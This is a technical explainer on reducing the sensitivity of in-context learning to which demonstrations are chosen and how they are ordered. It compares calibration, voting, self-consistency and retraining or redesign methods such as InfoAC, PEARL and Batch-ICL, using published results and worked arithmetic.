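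Tuning fits a prompt to one model and one kind of data. An order that suited one GPT-2 model failed on another, and the best examples differed between two sizes of Llama 2. A developer who changes the model should therefore run the development cases again, even for a routine update. The same applies when the messages change, for instance after the shop launches a product that customers describe in new terms. The development set then needs recent cases, because older ones don't test how well the prompt handles the new messages.

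The developer should also keep some labelled cases out of the search. The winning prompt's score on the development set will usually be too high, because the search selects partly for luck. With 250 cases, luck can easily decide between two similar orders. If only one of them is right on 10% of cases, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is √(0.10 / 250), or 2 percentage points.

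Retuning can also change many individual answers while overall accuracy barely changes. When several demonstration orders score about equally well, the shop can pick the one that changes the fewest previously correct answers.

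## Trials of correcting and combining the answers

A developer can also work on the model's output instead of the demonstrations. Output calibration rescales the label probabilities to cancel a bias from the prompt. Voting sends the same query with several demonstration sets and keeps the most common answer. Unlike searching for one good prompt, both methods can make the answers depend less on which demonstrations the developer chose.

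### Measuring a prompt's bias with an empty input

The biases in GPT-3 mostly shifted its probabilities in the same direction for every query. Zhao and colleagues measured this shift by replacing the query with text with no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased sentiment prompt should then give "Positive" and "Negative" 50% each. With one negative and one positive demonstration, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

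Their remedy, contextual calibration, divides by this bias. If c(y) is the probability of label y for the empty input and p(y) its probability for a real query, the corrected probability is

q(y) = [p(y) / c(y)] / Σₖ [p(k) / c(k)]

where the sum covers all the labels. Suppose the shop's prompt gives "billing" 0.7 and "technical" 0.3 for "N/A", and then gives a real message 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing produces 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33. Rescaled to sum to one, these become 0.39 and 0.61, so the answer changes from "billing" to "technical". With two labels, the correction simply moves the cut-off for "billing" from 0.5 to 0.7.

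How much the correction helps depends on the empty input. On SST-2 with one demonstration, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. Zhao and colleagues averaged over three inputs, which gave 79.0%.

The next table shows how the correction affected the two GPT-3 models with four demonstrations. Gains are in percentage points, and the standard deviations before and after correction are across five random demonstration sets.

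| Dataset | Gain, 2.7 billion | Standard deviation | Gain, 175 billion | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 20.8 | 10.2 → 7.8 | 0.7 | 3.3 → 1.0 |
| DBPedia | 5.0 | 12.8 → 7.5 | 2.3 | 5.8 → 4.0 |
| TREC | 12.8 | 11.5 → 13.2 | 9.5 | 7.6 → 1.4 |
| AGNews | 27.8 | 8.3 → 8.5 | 24.9 | 10.9 → 1.3 |
| CB | 10.7 | 11.9 → 4.7 | 15.5 | 19.4 → 6.7 |
| RTE | 10.5 | 1.4 → 4.7 | 1.7 | 11.9 → 8.1 |

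Accuracy rose in all twelve cases. The spread fell on every dataset for the large model but on only three of six for the small one. On fact completion with four demonstrations, the correction barely changed the large model's score, which went from 62.0% to 61.8%.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar divide between models. After calibration, the small GPT-2 they tested still scored from 26.1% to 79.5% on AGNews, depending on which of 30 demonstration sets it received. On Amazon reviews, calibration lowered GPT-2's average over five sets from 87.5% to 76.3% and raised the standard deviation from 3.7 to 14.0 points. But for the GPT-3 models Ada and Babbage, calibration reduced the standard deviation in seven of eight cases, including from 17.5 to 4.0 points for Ada on AGNews.

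The correction sometimes fails because it applies the same adjustment to every query. Moving the cut-offs can bring the answers from two demonstration sets into line if the sets produce the same ranking of the messages and differ only in how strongly they favour "billing". If the rankings differ, no pair of cut-offs will make all the answers match. The correction also fails when the empty input gives a poor estimate of the bias.

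### Estimating the bias from real text

*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) showed that the subject matter of a task can bias a model towards one label. The researchers asked GPT-J to sort tweets into "hate" and "neutral". The model favoured neither label when the tweet was replaced with random English words, but it put 95% on "hate" when the random words came from the tweets. It also labelled most of the real tweets as hateful, whichever demonstrations it was given. An input of "N/A" can't reveal this bias because it contains none of the tweets' vocabulary.

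Domain-context calibration draws random words from the task's unlabelled texts to match the length of an average text. It records the model's label probabilities for these words, repeats the process 20 times and averages the results. It then divides the model's label probabilities for each real input by this average, as in the original method. Fifty unlabelled texts were enough for a good estimate.

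The table gives macro-F1 scores with eight demonstrations, averaged over three sets of tweets. For each label, F1 combines the share of that label's cases the model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that label that are right. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over the labels.

| Model | No correction | Empty input | Random words from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
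| GPT-3 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 71.9 |

Fei and colleagues chose these datasets because GPT-J was strongly biased on them, so the gains are larger than they would be on a typical task. Across all their datasets, they report average improvements of 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3.

Random words work less well when the input has two parts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. If both parts read "N/A", the model may favour the label for "answers the question" because the parts match. The correction then penalises that label on real cases. Correcting with "N/A" lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a small Google model, from 81.2% to 56.9%, and correcting with random words lowered it to 65.6%.

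Zhou and colleagues instead estimate the bias from the queries. Their method, batch calibration, averages the model's score for each label over a batch of real queries and subtracts that average from each query's score for that label. It needs no labels or extra calls, and about ten queries gave a good estimate. The table compares the methods on 13 tasks, with one demonstration per label and five different demonstration sets.

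| Method | Extra calls per prompt | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| Contextual (empty input) | 1 | 62.4% | 77.8% |
| Domain-context (random words) | 20 | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| Batch (real queries) | 0 | 74.4% | 81.1% |

Batch calibration had the best average for both models, but it reduced the standard deviation across demonstration sets on more tasks for the smaller model, PaLM 2-S (10 of 13), than for PaLM 2-L (7 of 13). On some tasks, accuracy and standard deviation both rose. When PaLM 2-L judged whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, calibration raised its accuracy from 51.4%, close to guessing, to 64.8%, but also raised the standard deviation from 1.9 to 8.6 points.

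The method works best if the labels are about equally common among the queries. Suppose 90% of the shop's messages concern billing, and an unbiased prompt gives "billing" a probability of 0.8 for those messages and 0.2 for the others. The average is 0.74, and dividing by it would raise the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.74. A billing message that scored 0.70 would then be mislabelled "technical". With labelled cases, a developer can tune how strongly to apply the correction. In a test with one demonstration set, tuning raised PaLM 2-S's accuracy on CB from 75.0% to 83.9%, but raised its average over the 13 tasks by only one point.

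Zhou and colleagues also describe a version for live systems that updates the average as queries arrive. The label of a message near the cut-off could then depend on which messages came before it, so the correction would introduce a new kind of inconsistency while reducing another.

### What a correction needs from the model

All three methods require the probability of each label. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, consider this a critical limitation because many leading models are closed. GPT-6.2, for instance, does not return token probabilities. An operator could estimate them by sampling the same prompt many times, but even with 100 samples, the estimate of a 0.6 probability would have a standard error of about 0.05.

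Correction is also harder for models that reason before they answer. Their reasoning has usually determined the label before they write it, so the label's probability may be close to one even if another run would have reached the opposite conclusion. Dividing by a bias of 0.7 or 0.3 will rarely change an answer with a probability of 0.99.

With fixed demonstrations, a developer can measure the bias once and reuse the result. If retrieval selects different demonstrations for each query, each prompt has its own bias, and domain-context calibration would need 20 extra calls per query. Batch calibration would average over many different prompts and could miss the bias of any one of them.

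The models in these trials date from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the gains may not carry over to current models. Strong preferences for one label persist, as with Claude Opus 4.8 in the portrait test. Rescaling could correct such a preference only if the model still ranks the real and generated portraits correctly.

Corrections are also limited to what the model has already learned. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, applied batch calibration to Flan-T5. With this correction, in-context learning matched or beat fine-tuning on datasets the model had probably seen in training, but remained well behind on unfamiliar tasks.

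### Voting across demonstration sets

Voting needs only the answers, so it works with any model. If five prompts are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least three are right is

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.94

A vote would therefore cut the error rate from 20% to 6%. But the prompts all go to the same model, which will get some queries wrong whatever the demonstrations. Suppose every prompt fails on the same 10% of queries, and the other mistakes are independent. Each prompt's error rate is still 20%, but the vote cuts it only to 11%. If the prompts all fail on the same 15% of queries, the vote cuts it only to 15%.

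Voting lowers accuracy on two-label queries that the model is more likely to get wrong than right. If each prompt independently has a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote of five prompts has a 32% chance.

Tests of reordering suggest that different prompts lead to many of the same errors. When Chlon and colleagues averaged predictions over 16 orders of the demonstrations, nearly nine in ten of the remaining mistakes were on exam questions that were answered wrongly under every order. Even a perfect rule for choosing among the orders would not have corrected those mistakes. Answers might vary more across different sets of demonstrations than across different orders of one set.

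Li and colleagues measured voting over demonstration sets directly, using a version of Flan-T5 with under a billion parameters for their main tests. They tried three ways of combining the answers:

- a majority vote, weighted by the probability that each set gave to its chosen label;
- the average of the probabilities from all sets;
- the highest probability that any set gave to each label, rescaled to sum to one.

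The gains were very small. With the vote, macro-F1 rose from 13.0 to 13.7 on sentences from political manifestos and from 40.1 to 40.5 on a hate-speech dataset. Adding more demonstration sets barely changed performance on the manifestos. The model did badly on both tasks, and a vote can correct few errors when most prompts give the wrong answer. The result doesn't rule out larger gains for a better model on a task where its errors vary from prompt to prompt.

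Voting can make answers more stable as well as more accurate. The table shows how often a two-label answer would change if a developer replaced all the demonstrations with new ones. This rate depends on the chance that a random demonstration set produces the model's usual answer to that query.

| Chance of the usual answer | One set replaced by another | Five voting sets replaced by five others |
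|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 43% |

Voting almost eliminates flips on queries where the model's answer rarely changes, but it does little when the model is nearly undecided. It stabilizes wrong answers as effectively as right ones. These figures assume independent draws, and no trial described here measured how often voted answers flip.

Five sets of demonstrations require five calls per query, or 50,000 for an archive of 10,000 messages. The developer can stop as soon as three answers agree, because the remaining answers cannot change the result. With two labels and independent prompts that are each right 80% of the time, this reduces the average to 3.6 calls per query.

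### Several answers to one prompt

Self-consistency also takes the most common of several answers, but it samples them all from one prompt at a temperature above zero. The samples contain different lines of reasoning, so the method evens out chance differences between runs. Every sample still depends on the same demonstrations, so an unlucky set will affect them all.

Honda and Oka compared self-consistency, using three samples, with their own method, which has the model write a justification for every possible label before it chooses one. They tested both on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, using ANLI, which has three rounds of increasing difficulty. The eight demonstrations included written explanations. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across four draws.

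| ANLI round | One answer | Self-consistency, three samples | A reason for every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.6 ± 0.9 | 76.0 ± 0.8 | 77.4 ± 0.5 |
| 2 | 63.9 ± 0.7 | 65.6 ± 1.3 | 67.6 ± 1.9 |
| 3 | 65.1 ± 2.2 | 65.5 ± 2.4 | 67.7 ± 1.6 |

Self-consistency raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 points but needed three times as many answers, and the spread between draws fell in only one round. This fits the idea that the method does not address the choice of demonstrations. The evidence is rough because there were only four draws, and each changed the test cases as well as the demonstrations.

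Writing a reason for every label did better in all three rounds, though it takes more text than a single explanation. It seems to help most when the queries differ from the demonstrations. On question pairs from the same source as the demonstrations, GPT-4o recognised paraphrases 78.9% of the time with a reason for each label, compared with 83.7% with plain demonstrations.

### Agreement as a reason to trust or withhold an answer

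A product can use disagreement between prompts to decide which answers to send to a person. How well this works depends on whether the prompts make the same mistakes. If five prompts were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the split of votes would be a very good guide to whether the majority answer was right.

| Votes | Share of queries | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
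| 5 to 0 | 33% | 99.9% |
| 4 to 1 | 42% | 98.5% |
| 3 to 2 | 26% | 80% |

The shop could accept every answer with at least four votes and pass the remaining quarter to an employee. The accepted answers would be right 99% of the time.

Shared errors can eliminate this advantage. In the earlier case, where every prompt fails on the same 10% of queries and the other mistakes are independent, the same rule would accept 91% of the answers, and 89% of those would be right. The majority answer would also be right on 89% of the queries the rule held back. Agreement would then not help predict accuracy, because the shared mistakes would all look like confident answers.

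Real results fall between these extremes, at least for repeated prompts. Cicek and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the same prompt ten times for each business hypothesis. The model was right 84% of the time when all ten answers agreed and roughly 54% when they didn't, so disagreement was a useful warning. But about 70% of the wrong answers were on hypotheses the model got wrong all ten times, and a rule based on agreement would have accepted all of those. Using a different set of demonstrations in each run might have exposed more of these errors.

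The model's probabilities could supplement the vote count if they matched its accuracy. This match is called confidence calibration, and it is separate from the correction of label bias. Li and colleagues measured it by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On the manifestos, the gap was 0.476 for single prompts, 0.469 with the majority vote, and 0.415 when they took each label's highest probability across demonstration sets. The majority vote barely reduced the gap because their version averages probabilities only from the sets that produced the winning label, and so ignores the sets that produced other labels.

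Their confidence figures should be read with caution. They report a gap of 0.915 between confidence and accuracy on SST-2, where the model was right 95% of the time. With two labels, the chosen one should have a probability of at least 0.5, so the gap could not exceed about 0.53.

Different prompts can lead a model to the same wrong answer. The tweets' vocabulary pushed GPT-J towards "hate" under every demonstration set that Fei and colleagues examined, so a vote across prompts would have produced the same mistake. Correcting each prompt's probabilities before combining the answers would help in this case, but not if all the demonstration sets came from a store with the same labelling error, or if the model lacked the knowledge to answer.

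Operators who check only the disputed answers will miss mistakes on which every prompt agrees. To estimate how common those mistakes are, they also have to check some of the undisputed answers. If an employee checked 200 undisputed answers and found 28 wrong, the estimated error rate for such answers would be 14%, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.

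## Trials of retraining or redesigning the model

Improving the prompt or correcting the answers leaves the model itself as sensitive to its demonstrations as before. Xiang and colleagues gave a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model the demonstrations most similar to each film review, and the model was no less sensitive to their order. A developer with access to the model's weights can instead train it to give the same answer whatever the order of the demonstrations, or change the computation so that order cannot affect the answer.

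### Training a model to give the same answer in every order

Causal attention makes a demonstration's representation depend on its position. InfoAC, a training method from Xiang and colleagues, is meant to remove this dependence. Each training step presents the same ten demonstrations and query in eight orders.

The first goal is to align each demonstration's representations across positions. A frozen copy of the original model computes the demonstration's representation when it is placed last, where it can draw on all the others. Training then moves its representations at earlier positions towards that one.

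The second goal is to make the predictions agree. If hᵢ is the model's final representation under order i, just before it produces an answer, and h̄ is the average over the eight orders, the penalty is

Σᵢ (1 − cos(hᵢ, h̄))

where cos is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction. With only two orders and representations (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), each cosine is 0.71 and the penalty is 0.59. It falls to zero when the two representations point the same way. Neither goal uses the correct answer to the query.

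The table gives results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. An order-dependent case is one that the model got right by majority vote over 20 orders but wrong in at least one of them.

| Task | Order-dependent, before | After | Majority-vote accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 5 ratings | 60.5% | 17.1% | 49.1% | 50.5% |
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 8.0% | 1.5% | 93.5% | 94.4% |
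| Duplicate questions | 50.1% | 11.7% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Next number in a sequence | 34.8% | 13.4% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| Rounding numbers | 41.2% | 13.0% | 24.4% | 24.9% |

Alignment provided most of the improvement. On the five-level reviews, alignment alone reduced the order-dependent share to 29.7%, and adding the penalty on differing predictions reduced it to 17.1%.

The gain held when the demonstrations came from a new pool of examples for the same task. On the five-level reviews, the share was 17.6% with the pool used in training and 18.8% with a different one. The model had trained with ten demonstrations, and the gain also held for other numbers, though less well for large ones.

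| Demonstrations | Before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62.3% | 15.5% |
| 20 | 55.7% | 23.2% |
| 50 | 59.2% | 30.9% |

These figures leave out cases that the model usually got wrong, which make up most of the two number tasks. A model can also become more consistent by relying less on its demonstrations. The stable accuracy is reassuring, but Xiang and colleagues did not test the trained models without demonstrations or with unfamiliar labels, tests that would show whether the models still learned from the demonstrations. The researchers also trained a separate version of the model for each task.

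### Training against the hardest orders

A developer could simply shuffle the demonstrations during training. This trains the model for a low average error, so a few orders can still work badly. Suppose one model has losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.4 in three orders, and another has 0.7 in all three. Training on random orders favours the first model, because its average is 0.6. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, train for the worst order instead, which favours the second:

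minimise over the weights θ: the maximum over orders π of loss(θ; π(D), x, y)

Trying every order of the demonstrations at each training step would take too long, so a second, smaller network learns to propose difficult orders. It scores pairs of demonstrations by how much swapping them might hurt the language model. An algorithm then rescales the rows and columns of the table of scores until each sums to one. For example, a table with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1) becomes one with rows (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67), so the first demonstration stays first two times in three. The network draws an order from these probabilities, and the language model trains on it. The developer trains the two networks in turn and discards the smaller one afterwards, so answering a query takes no more computation than before.

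Chen and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 13 tasks and tested it on four others, with 100 cases each. They scored each answer by its word overlap with a reference answer. The "worst" score uses, for each case, the order of demonstrations that gave the lowest score.

| Demonstrations | Ordinary training, average | Worst | Random shuffling, average | Worst | PEARL, average | Worst |
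|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.3 | 49.4 | 57.5 | 48.6 | 62.9 | 56.4 |
| 3 | 57.8 | 38.3 | 56.1 | 39.7 | 63.1 | 46.9 |
| 4 | 59.7 | 30.6 | 57.7 | 31.8 | 63.1 | 39.6 |

PEARL raised both the average and worst scores. Random shuffling barely changed the worst score, and it lowered the average by about 2 points with three or four demonstrations. But the model trained with PEARL remained very sensitive to order. With four demonstrations, the gap between the average and worst scores narrowed only from 29.1 to 23.5 points. Part of the remaining gap may be harmless, because two of the tasks ask for free text, where a good answer in different words scores poorly. On multiple-choice questions, which largely avoid this problem, the gap narrowed from 23.3 to 16.4 points.

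Chen and colleagues trained a much smaller model from scratch on a single kind of task, linear functions, and it did better. With five demonstrations, its average error fell from 1.28 to 0.87, and its error under the worst ordering of the demonstrations fell from 5.03 to 1.33. That model trained for 500,000 steps, whereas Llama 3 was fine-tuned for 246, so longer training might help larger models too.

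PEARL trained the model with five demonstrations, but it also raised the worst-order score by 24% to 40% in relative terms when the model was shown 8 to 64. Nobody can try every order of 64 demonstrations, so the true worst score may be lower than the one measured.

The same trial included InfoAC, which performed much worse on new tasks than in its original tests. With four demonstrations, it raised the worst score from 30.6 to 33.0 but lowered the average from 59.7 to 58.6. A rival team ran this comparison and used a different measure, but the results suggest that a gain on new examples of a familiar task may not carry over to new tasks.

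Neither kind of training guarantees that order will have no effect. A standard model would have this guarantee if it could learn to restore any shuffled input to one fixed order. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a simplified transformer made only of causal attention layers cannot learn to do this. The proof does not rule out other ways to reach the guarantee.

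A program outside the model can easily keep the order consistent by sorting the demonstrations alphabetically before it builds the prompt, so the same set always produces the same prompt. But the answer still depends on one arbitrary order, which may be a bad one, and a new demonstration can land in the middle of the list and shift those after it.

### Processing each demonstration separately

Order cannot affect the answer if the computation treats the demonstrations as an unordered set. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Batch-ICL*, do this without retraining the model:

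1. Write a separate prompt for each demonstration, containing only that demonstration and the query.
2. Run each prompt through the model up to a chosen layer, and record the attention output at the query's last token.
3. Average these outputs.
4. Run the query through the model without demonstrations, and replace its attention output at the same layer and token with the average.
5. Let the remaining layers compute the answer.

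With N demonstrations, the average is

f̄ = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

where fᵢ depends only on demonstration i and the query. Rearranging the demonstrations rearranges the terms of the sum, which leaves the total unchanged. If three demonstrations give outputs of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, the average is 0.6 in all six orders. Everything after step 3 depends on the demonstrations only through this average, so the answer cannot depend on their order either. The one exception is rounding, which can change the last digits of a sum, and a program can avoid that by always adding the terms in the same sequence.

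The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with four demonstrations, and the standard deviation across ten demonstration sets. The task in MRPC is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases.

| Dataset | Ordinary prompt | Batch-ICL |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 63.8 ± 15.1 | 69.7 ± 11.4 |
| RTE | 78.1 ± 4.2 | 79.2 ± 3.5 |
| QNLI | 51.1 ± 2.5 | 56.7 ± 0.9 |
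| AGNews | 30.5 ± 6.3 | 31.4 ± 3.9 |
| MRPC | 52.4 ± 14.8 | 56.5 ± 0.6 |

Average accuracy also rose on all five datasets for the 7-billion-parameter version. But the ordinary prompts were a weak comparison. They scored 63.8% on SST-2, where the chat version of the same model reached 93.5% by majority vote with ten demonstrations, and they did little better on AGNews than guessing among four topics.

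Batch-ICL removes the effect of order but does not match the accuracy of the best order. On SST-2 with four demonstrations, it beat 71% of the possible orders on the larger model and 65% on the smaller one. A developer with labelled cases might therefore do better by searching for a good order. Batch-ICL also needs labelled cases to choose the layer for each task, and Zhang and colleagues used 300 for this.

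Batch-ICL can save computation, because attention requires computation that grows with the square of the prompt's length. If every input and every label has length T, an ordinary prompt with four demonstrations has length 9T and needs about 81T² units of computation. Batch-ICL instead uses four prompts of length 3T and one of length T, which together need 37T². In a test on AGNews, Batch-ICL took 513 seconds and ordinary prompts took 697. There may be no saving in a product that sends the same demonstrations with every query, because it can store the computation for them. Each new query then needs about 9T² units in an ordinary prompt and 13T² with Batch-ICL, which has to process the query five times.

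Batch-ICL seems better suited to classification than to text generation. Chen and colleagues state that the kind of merging it uses harms text generation. Zhang and colleagues tested it on only one text-generation task, translation from English to French, where its score for overlap with reference translations fell slightly, from 67.9 to 67.6.

### Changing which positions can exchange information

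Separate processing also prevents the model from using one demonstration to interpret another. In *Rethinking Invariance in In-context Learning*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider this a reason order-invariant designs often lose accuracy. The earlier designs they tested, including Batch-ICL, often did worse than ordinary prompts. Their design, InvICL, lets each demonstration draw on all the others. The table compares the options for demonstrations A, B and C.

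| Design | A can draw on | B can draw on | C can draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attention | nothing else | A | A and B |
| Full attention | B and C | A and C | A and B |
| Separate processing | nothing else | nothing else | nothing else |
| InvICL | B and C | A and C | A and B |

A language model develops in-context learning partly by predicting the label of each example in its training text. Under full attention, the position that has to predict a label already has access to it, so the model can copy the label and learns little. InvICL instead predicts each demonstration's label from only the other demonstrations (leave-one-out) and computes all these predictions in a single pass. Fang and colleagues report that it beat both ordinary prompts and earlier order-invariant designs on most of their datasets.

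*Set-LLM* (2025) removes the effect of order within a set of inputs by changing both the model's attention and its position encoding, since changing attention alone would leave the positions numbered. Its accuracy did not drop under the most harmful orders, and it beat the strongest alternative on all four benchmarks. It needed only one run per question, whereas voting over every order of four items takes 24.

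Some researchers began with small models designed for unordered sets. In *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning* (2023), Chen, Xie and colleagues found that such a model predicted linear functions better than ordinary transformers when the test data differed from the training data. Transformers that gave every demonstration the same position encoding also did well. *DeepOSets* (2024) also treats the demonstrations as a set and processes them in parallel. PEARL's developers object that the set-based model from 2023 is too small for complex language tasks.

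Work from 2026 has added more to the theory than to the evidence on large language models. *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (2026) proves that the order of demonstrations cannot change the predictions of its transformer design, TAIL. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) concludes that a small model treats its examples as a set, because removing the position encoding changed its accuracy on an artificial task only from 78.3% to 78.2%. However, nearly equal accuracies do not prove that individual answers stayed the same.

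Two other papers apply similar ideas to lists of options a model must choose from. *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (2026) has the model process each option independently of the others, and *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) uses a related form of attention. The same techniques could work for demonstrations, but options are a simpler case because a model can often judge one option without the rest.

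### Who can use these methods

All these methods require access to the model's internals. A company that rents GPT-6.2 or Claude cannot change the model's attention or read the output of a middle layer, so it would have to rely on the provider to apply the methods.

Developers with their own models can do this training with modest computing resources. Most of the InfoAC runs took under four hours, and the PEARL fine-tuning of Llama 3 used a single graphics chip. Both methods train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones unchanged. A larger model would need more computing power, and the developer would have to check that the training had not damaged its other abilities.

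The main trials of InfoAC, PEARL and Batch-ICL used open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Larger and instruction-tuned models are often less sensitive already, so they may gain less from these methods.

### When order carries meaning

An order-invariant model cannot use information that only the order of its demonstrations contains. Suppose each demonstration gives one month's advertising budget and sales, without the date. Sales of 10, 20 and 30 suggest growth, while the reverse order suggests decline, but the model must make the same forecast from both. The same problem arises if later examples reflect a newer policy, or if each worked solution builds on the one before.

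Chung and colleagues argue that a model learns step by step from a series of worked solutions. If they are right, an order-invariant design would lose the benefit of a well-planned sequence. Restarting the position numbers in Qwen2.5 had a similar drawback, making its predictions much worse when the first demonstration was the relevant one.

Developers can keep some of this information about order by writing it into the text, for instance by dating each demonstration. The order within a single demonstration is also preserved, because these designs ignore only the order of the demonstrations. InfoAC and PEARL train the model to disregard order rather than removing it completely. Neither trial included a task where the order of the demonstrations mattered.

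### Different examples can still change the answer

Order invariance doesn't keep a model's answer the same when the set of demonstrations changes. The shop's two employees would still get different answers for the frozen payment page, whatever order they put their examples in.

In *Order Matters*, selection sensitivity was slightly larger than order sensitivity, so removing the effect of order would leave a large part of the problem. But Batch-ICL reduced the standard deviation across demonstration sets in nine of ten comparisons. Part of that reduction probably came from removing the effect of order, since an ordinary prompt shows each set in an order that may or may not suit it. A smaller spread can also mean that the model gives nearly every case the same label, and the MRPC results do not rule this out.

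*Implicit In-context Learning* (2024) addresses the choice of demonstrations more directly. Its method condenses the demonstrations into a single list of numbers (a context vector) and adds their effect to the model without placing them in the prompt. The researchers drew 20 random groups of demonstrations, picked the one that did worst in ordinary prompts, and found that the method still performed well with it. This test favours the new method, because a group chosen for its poor results in ordinary prompts may not be bad for another method.

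The context vector also changed little when the researchers altered which labels went with which inputs. This makes the vector less sensitive to mislabelled examples, but it could also make the vector unsuitable for a company with its own definition of "billing", because the model can learn that definition only from the labels.
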